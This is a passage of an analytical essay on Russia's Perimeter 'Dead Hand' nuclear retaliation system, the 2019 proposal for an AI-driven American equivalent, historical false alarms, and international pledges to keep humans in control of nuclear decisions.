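Khalin wrote in one article that Russia's leaders now had virtually reliable technical means to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. The automatic mode would bypass the officer who makes the final decision. If Khalin is right, the machinery Belyakov wanted in 1985 is now available.

That is a claim about what the equipment can do. As Khodorkovsky points out, the leadership would first have to put the system into automatic mode, and nothing in the published quotations from Khalin indicates that it has done so or plans to in a crisis. Nor do the quotations specify which readings would count as an attack or whether the officers on duty could interrupt the sequence. They also don't show whether a Russian government wants the automatic mode only as a fallback in case the crew in the mountain died, accepted it because the engineers could provide it cheaply,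 or intends to use it.

Podvig doubts that the choice of mode matters much at this point in the chain, since an operator who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does no more than an automatic circuit would. But some operators distrust the panel, and the officers recognised the mistaken preliminary command as an error, which is a good reason to keep a person at the key.

### Reactivated, or never switched off?

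Danwatch says in its headline that Russia has "reactivated" a doomsday system. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at Stanford University, told the outlet that the simplest explanation was that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". In the *Sunday Times* article, as InternetUA retells it, Lewis attributes this to Russian worry about American capabilities. He was not surprised to see Russia burying more things because, in his view, conventional weapons are becoming more accurate and the risk of nuclear war is growing. Andy Weber, an assistant secretary of defence under President Obama, said that Putin was very paranoid about strikes aimed at killing the leadership.

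Podvig replied within days, telling The Insider, "Nothing was ever deactivated." On his blog he accepted that Russia had recently completed a significant upgrade of Kosvinsky Kamen, but he saw no sign that it had changed the principles on which the command system works. He did not find the project paranoid, because any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack. He also noted that the Dossier Center, which had quoted him in its own story, avoided the word "reactivation" there, unlike its partners in their stories.

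Podvig is more convincing here, because Russia can only have "reactivated" Perimeter if it had once switched the system off, and the amount of steel used in construction cannot show that it did. Seven years before the heavy construction began, Karakaev said the system was on duty, and in the year construction began, Yesin said it was functioning. Podvig reads the unit's chronology as proof that the facility, too, had been operating for some time. Danwatch writes that military analysts believed for decades that Object 1335 had fallen dormant, but Blair, at least, did not. In 2003 he wrote in the *Washington Post* that American nuclear planners regarded Kosvinsky as the "crown jewel" of Russia's wartime command system because it could send very-low-frequency radio signals out through the granite.

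Andreyev's date is the most awkward fact for Podvig, because if the facility went on combat duty only in 2023, it is unclear what it was doing before. Most likely, the new equipment that Khalin had been working on since the mid-2000s entered service that year. Armed forces normally test a replacement for years while the old installation stays in use. But neither Karakaev nor Yesin said how well the old installation worked, and parts of it may have decayed in the 1990s without anyone formally switching it off.

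Lewis's account of Russian motives does not depend on the word "reactivated" and could explain an upgrade equally well. His view may even be close to Podvig's. Marina Yesina's 2026 article in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*, quotes Lewis as saying that the Dead Hand is undergoing large-scale *modernisation*.

The last of the recorded purchases came before the United States dropped bunker-busting bombs in Iran in June 2025, so the bombing cannot have prompted them, though it is a popular explanation for the modernisation. Tom Røseth, who teaches at Norway's military staff college, told the investigators that Russia was protecting the site from every kind of attack, and in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's version he mentions the bombing. American programmes already visible in 2020 are more likely causes. TWZ listed several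 at the time, including a more accurate nuclear bomb, a 30,000-pound conventional bomb for deeply buried targets, and hypersonic weapons that could arrive with almost no warning. Khalin's new control component is older than most of these, so the modernisation probably had no single trigger.

### The Russian reaction

According to NV, the Kremlin did not answer questions from the three outlets. No public comment from it on the findings had surfaced by early December 2026. The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta and its sister magazine Rodina both summarised the investigation without denying any of it, and repeated its claim that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Neither quoted the defence ministry.

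Russian state television took Podvig's side of the argument, though it did not cite him. On its news site Vesti, Yelizaveta Tyulyubayeva (2026), in *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"*, reported that the system worked around the clock and had never stopped. She quoted Mikhail Khodarenok, a colonel and military commentator, as saying that an enemy who hoped to paralyse the leadership and escape retaliation would suffer unacceptable damage in any event. Khodarenok's statement is closer to a warning than Karakaev's, but he was not speaking for the government.

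These outlets' accounts of how Perimeter works call for caution. The Rossiyskaya Gazeta article states, without a source, that software based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command rockets. When SB News attacked *The Sunday Times* that December, it dismissed this claim as a horror story from the British press, although Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's own newspaper, had published it more than two months earlier. The Rossiyskaya Gazeta article also says, again without a source, that leaders can start Perimeter on a timer, which sounds like the design that Moscow gave up. It quotes a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently a garbled reference to Valery Yarynich, who died in 2012.

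## The 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand, and AI in nuclear command

Rossiyskaya Gazeta gave no source for its claim that artificial intelligence decides whether to launch Perimeter's command rockets. Seven years earlier, two American deterrence specialists had proposed giving AI similar power in the United States. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. They thought the usual remedies were inadequate, and argued that an AI system with prepared responses could act in the time that remained and that adversaries would again expect certain retaliation.

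### How much time is left

Warning times have been shrinking since the 1950s. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. The article's worst new case is the hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thought it might hit its target six minutes after launch. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which radar may miss and an enemy could use to knock out command posts before the main attack.

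Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in the same magazine a month later with *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019), which assessed the new Russian weapons one at a time. Avangard, a glider that rides into space on a ballistic missile, is slower over a long path than an ordinary warhead, so it gives leaders more warning, though its target stays unclear for longer. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, cannot reach the bomber headquarters in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington. Cruise missiles fired from offshore could hit the capital with little warning, but Soviet submarines already posed that threat in the Cold War.

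This rebuts most of the list, but O'Brien does not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile, the source of the six-minute figure. The original article acknowledged that this missile was still in development in 2019. Even with such a missile, the six-minute figure matters only if the president has to decide before the warheads land.

Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, put more weight on a different fear, that the whole command network, including the part meant to survive an attack, would fail before an order could go out. He did not answer O'Brien on particular weapons. The risk of network failure is a better argument, because surviving missiles are useless without an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to solve the same problem, and did so without making anyone decide faster.

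### The remedies they set aside

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to AI. First, the United States could make its forces and command posts tough enough to survive a first strike and then retaliate. They objected that this would mean accepting many American deaths, perhaps including the president's, and changing a modernisation plan already due to cost $494 billion over ten years. Second, it could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, a policy they called antithetical to American values but possibly better than destruction. Third, it could station missiles so close to its adversaries that their leaders had equally little time to respond and agreed to negotiate, but this would fail if one power, such as China, did not join the talks.

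The 2019 proposal was too critical of riding out an attack before retaliating. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Matt Field for *Strangelove redux* (2019) that a country sure of its ability to retaliate can tolerate some variation in how fast attacks arrive. The proposal points out that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. But launching while the enemy's missiles are in the air does not stop them either, so Americans die under both plans if deterrence fails.

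Few people dispute that the American network needs modernising, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) calls the work long overdue. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to keep somebody in charge, such as more mobile command posts, duplicate communications and mid-air refuelling for the next presidential aircraft. He also mentions letters of last resort, the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if the government no longer exists.

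### What the machine would have to do

In the proposed system, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. The president would thus be predelegating launch authority to a machine, on looser terms than those once given to American commanders, who needed signs of nuclear explosions on American soil before they could act.

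Horowitz's main technical objection is that designers would have to train the system entirely on simulated data, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Lowther and McGiffin partly concede this, noting that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, while nuclear war allows no such practice. They expect AI to ease the time problem only "to a small degree".

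O'Brien adds that Go players can at least see where every stone is. Before a war, an enemy would have good reason to feed the sensors false data, and once fighting began it would destroy some of the sensors and the lines connecting them. A system that launched based on such data would be dangerous, and one designed with enough caution to ignore these disturbances might do no better than the people it replaced.

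Lowther complained that critics had attacked a "straw man". He wrote that the title was a provocation and that AI was only one of four options. He expected AI to improve quickly, and argued that people make mistakes too. He added that the United States had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of security, and that an AI system would also need them.

He was right about the pace of progress, and the objection that AI is not clever enough is now much weaker. The lack of data remains a problem, because even a more capable system has no real nuclear attack to learn from, and its makers have none to test it on. Layers of checking also take time, which the system is meant to save. As for the straw man, the original article does say that the choice among the options is not its main concern, but it also describes, in earnest, a system that "detects, decides, and directs".

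### A different job from Perimeter's

People who discuss AI and nuclear weapons often cite Perimeter as a precedent. Pranay Vaddi of Sandia National Laboratories, speaking in a personal capacity in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, brought it up to show that the issue is old. Lowther and McGiffin say their proposed system would do much more than a dead man's switch, because it "would determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat".

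Perimeter has much less to assess than an early-warning system does. Nuclear explosions at home and a dead line to the leadership are both fairly easy to confirm, and no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. An early-warning system has to interpret signs of a possible attack before anything has exploded. In 1979 and 1980, American duty officers held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about missile launches and similar events, of which fewer than 100 a year looked as if they might threaten North America. If the number were 100, an AI system that judged 99.9 per cent of them correctly would still mistake one for an attack about every ten years.

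Khromov told Podvig that the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers can at least try to calculate that probability for codes and relays, but it is hard to know what numbers they would use for a learning system that judges a kind of attack nobody has seen.

The self-restraint argument does not apply to the proposed American system either. Perimeter could calm a frightened leader because it worked after the explosions, so he lost less by waiting. A system that acts before impact removes the wait. The Soviet precedent therefore supports riding out an attack, an option the two Americans set aside, more than it supports the AI system they named after the Soviet one.

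The American proposal does share Perimeter's difficulty of deciding when to switch the system on. Podvig writes that in peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent the preliminary command. Lowther and McGiffin do not say when their AI would be on. If it ran all the time, any false alarm could set it off. If the president activated it only in a crisis, as Belyakov wanted for the Soviet system, it would give no protection against a surprise attack, which is what worries Lowther and McGiffin most.

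Moscow gave up the design with a timer because a missing signal might mean only that a relay had failed. Similarly, if an American system lost its satellites in a conventional war, the loss could be mistaken for a nuclear attack.

The article is also unreliable on Soviet history. It states that Washington, once it knew of Perimeter, used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. This claim is hard to reconcile with Thompson's finding that George Shultz had never heard of the system, or with Presidential Directive 59.

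### Where a person makes a difference

O'Brien quotes an old IBM training document that says a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Podvig thinks the focus on the final decision is misplaced, since an officer may turn his key as mechanically as a circuit would. He worries more about the assessment of early-warning data, where computers already do much of the work.

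His main example is American, and he reconstructs it in a 2023 post on his blog, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. A 47-cent computer chip began inserting the digit 2 at random into messages about incoming missiles. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD, which received data from all the sensors, reported that none had detected anything.

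False numbers kept appearing at different command posts, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. According to a Senate report, every command post was by then convinced that the data were wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference at 2.49, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

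Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing, because people tend to follow their checklists. He adds that if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, since NORAD might not have known how the AI reached it. The episode is slightly weaker evidence than he suggests, because nobody came close to launching anything and the steps the officers took were reversible. The officers also judged the data correctly within minutes but had no procedure for acting on that judgement, which is a reason to change the checklist.

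Soviet officers did better in the mid-1970s, when a technical malfunction automatically sent a preliminary command to about thirty command centres and only one missile division obeyed it. According to a footnote in Podvig's 2025 paper, Yarynich, who described the incident, used "preliminary command" in another sense, for an order to raise readiness in a crisis. So the officers were not deciding whether to unlock a nuclear launch, and the incident happened roughly a decade before Perimeter entered service.

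It is still good evidence that people in such posts do not carry out orders automatically, because an automatic system would have carried out the order in all thirty places. But those officers were judging a strange order in peacetime, whereas the team in Perimeter's bunker would see signs of real nuclear explosions and have nobody left to ask.

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm involved an earlier stage of the sequence. On 26 September 1983 the satellite system's computer reported one American launch and then several more. Checks of the equipment found no fault, but the visual picture did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more than a few missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable.

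In a 2022 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig praises Petrov's courage but doubts that he averted a war. At least three levels of command stood above him, and the General Staff and political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command. The episode is therefore poor evidence about the final turn of the launch keys, but it better supports having people assess warnings, since Petrov drew on knowledge of politics and strategy that the satellite software lacked.

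Petrov also distrusted the machine. Podvig says the operators' low opinion of their equipment helped keep Soviet false alarms under control. Operators would trust a more reliable system more, which could make its rare errors harder to catch. Field describes a study in which pilots told researchers that they would not act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they acted on the warning alone, then claimed there had been other evidence. Horowitz fears that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment".

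Yarynich's admission that he could not say whether he would have launched is weaker evidence, because only Thompson reports it and Yarynich was answering a hypothetical question long after the event. A Soviet missile officer's memoir in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gives some idea of the strain in a real crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, he took a telegraph tape with a wartime signal to the lieutenant-colonel on duty, who knew what it meant. The lieutenant-colonel's hands were trembling. If a man who knew Perimeter as well as Yarynich did could not predict his own choice, the officer in the bunker does more than pass on an order. That uncertainty is a safeguard against false signals, but it also makes retaliation less certain when the signals are true, which helps explain why some Soviet officials wanted a machine to make the decision.

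Podvig is probably right that the greater danger lies in the assessment, but the last officer is worth keeping because keeping him does little harm and he might refuse. His value also depends on Russia still waiting for explosions before launching. Since 2020 its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are approaching, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain. If Moscow really adopted launch on warning, a mistake by Petrov's successors would be much harder to correct.

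### What governments have promised

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper on responsible nuclear practices to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the paper, cited in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), they undertook to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" seems to cover the assessment of early warning, the stage that worries Podvig. The American and Chinese statement of 16 November 2024 commits the two countries only to human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so an AI could assess the warning and recommend a launch without breaching it.

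The AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this easily because neither would ever have considered the alternative, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over such decisions. Soviet history only partly supports this argument. Moscow rejected the automatic system, but senior officials had approved a design and lobbied for it.

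On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. The resolution cites earlier promises by the United States, China, Britain and France, but none of the four voted for it.

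Russia explained its vote in committee on 30 October, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that states should not separate nuclear AI from wider strategic stability, and that the discussion should take place mainly among countries with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. This last objection has some basis. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them favour keeping humans in the loop, but that it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. Under a weak definition, an officer who responds mechanically to a red light would count as a human in the loop.

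The American reasons are harder to establish, because the United States spoke at the same meeting about six other drafts but not this one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "creating a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. Klare regards the nuclear vote as consistent with that outlook. That objection would fit the nuclear text poorly, because Mexico, which introduced the text, had told the committee that it created no new mechanism or process.

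### Russian views on AI

Oleg Shakirov surveyed the Russian literature for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). According to study notes on Knowt about his report, Karakaev said that the system for delivering combat orders was automated but not automatic, and rejected the idea that better AI would eliminate human duty shifts. Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, wrote that no level of AI should exclude people from the control of nuclear weapons. Yury Anoshko, who heads a company that works on early-warning systems, wanted people to make any decision based on early-warning data, and cited the film *The Terminator* as a warning. Sergey Suchkov, the head of Russia's missile-warning centre, gave an example from March 2022, when the equipment automatically detected a North Korean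 launch and the staff then did the final analysis and confirmed it.

Some writers in the same literature nevertheless favor using AI at the stage that worries Podvig. Andrey Zhuravlev, a lieutenant colonel, argued that neural networks should process radar imagery because there is now too much for people to handle. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian arms control researcher, wanted AI to assess an attack's scale, source and possible intent. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, reports that elements of AI already support decisions about managing strategic nuclear forces, and warns that they could entirely replace human analysis of a military situation.

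According to Knowt, Stefanovich also thought that a fully automated retaliatory strike by Perimeter was technically feasible but that people remained in control. He thought handing authority to machines could be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. Khalin's later claim that the command post in the Urals can work in automatic mode is compatible with both this view and Karakaev's statement, provided that mode stays off.

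Lin (2025), writing in the Texas National Security Review, thinks states are unlikely to agree to limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems, because compliance would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. At a post with both of Khalin's modes, an inspector who found the equipment in automated mode would still not know which mode its operators would use in a crisis.
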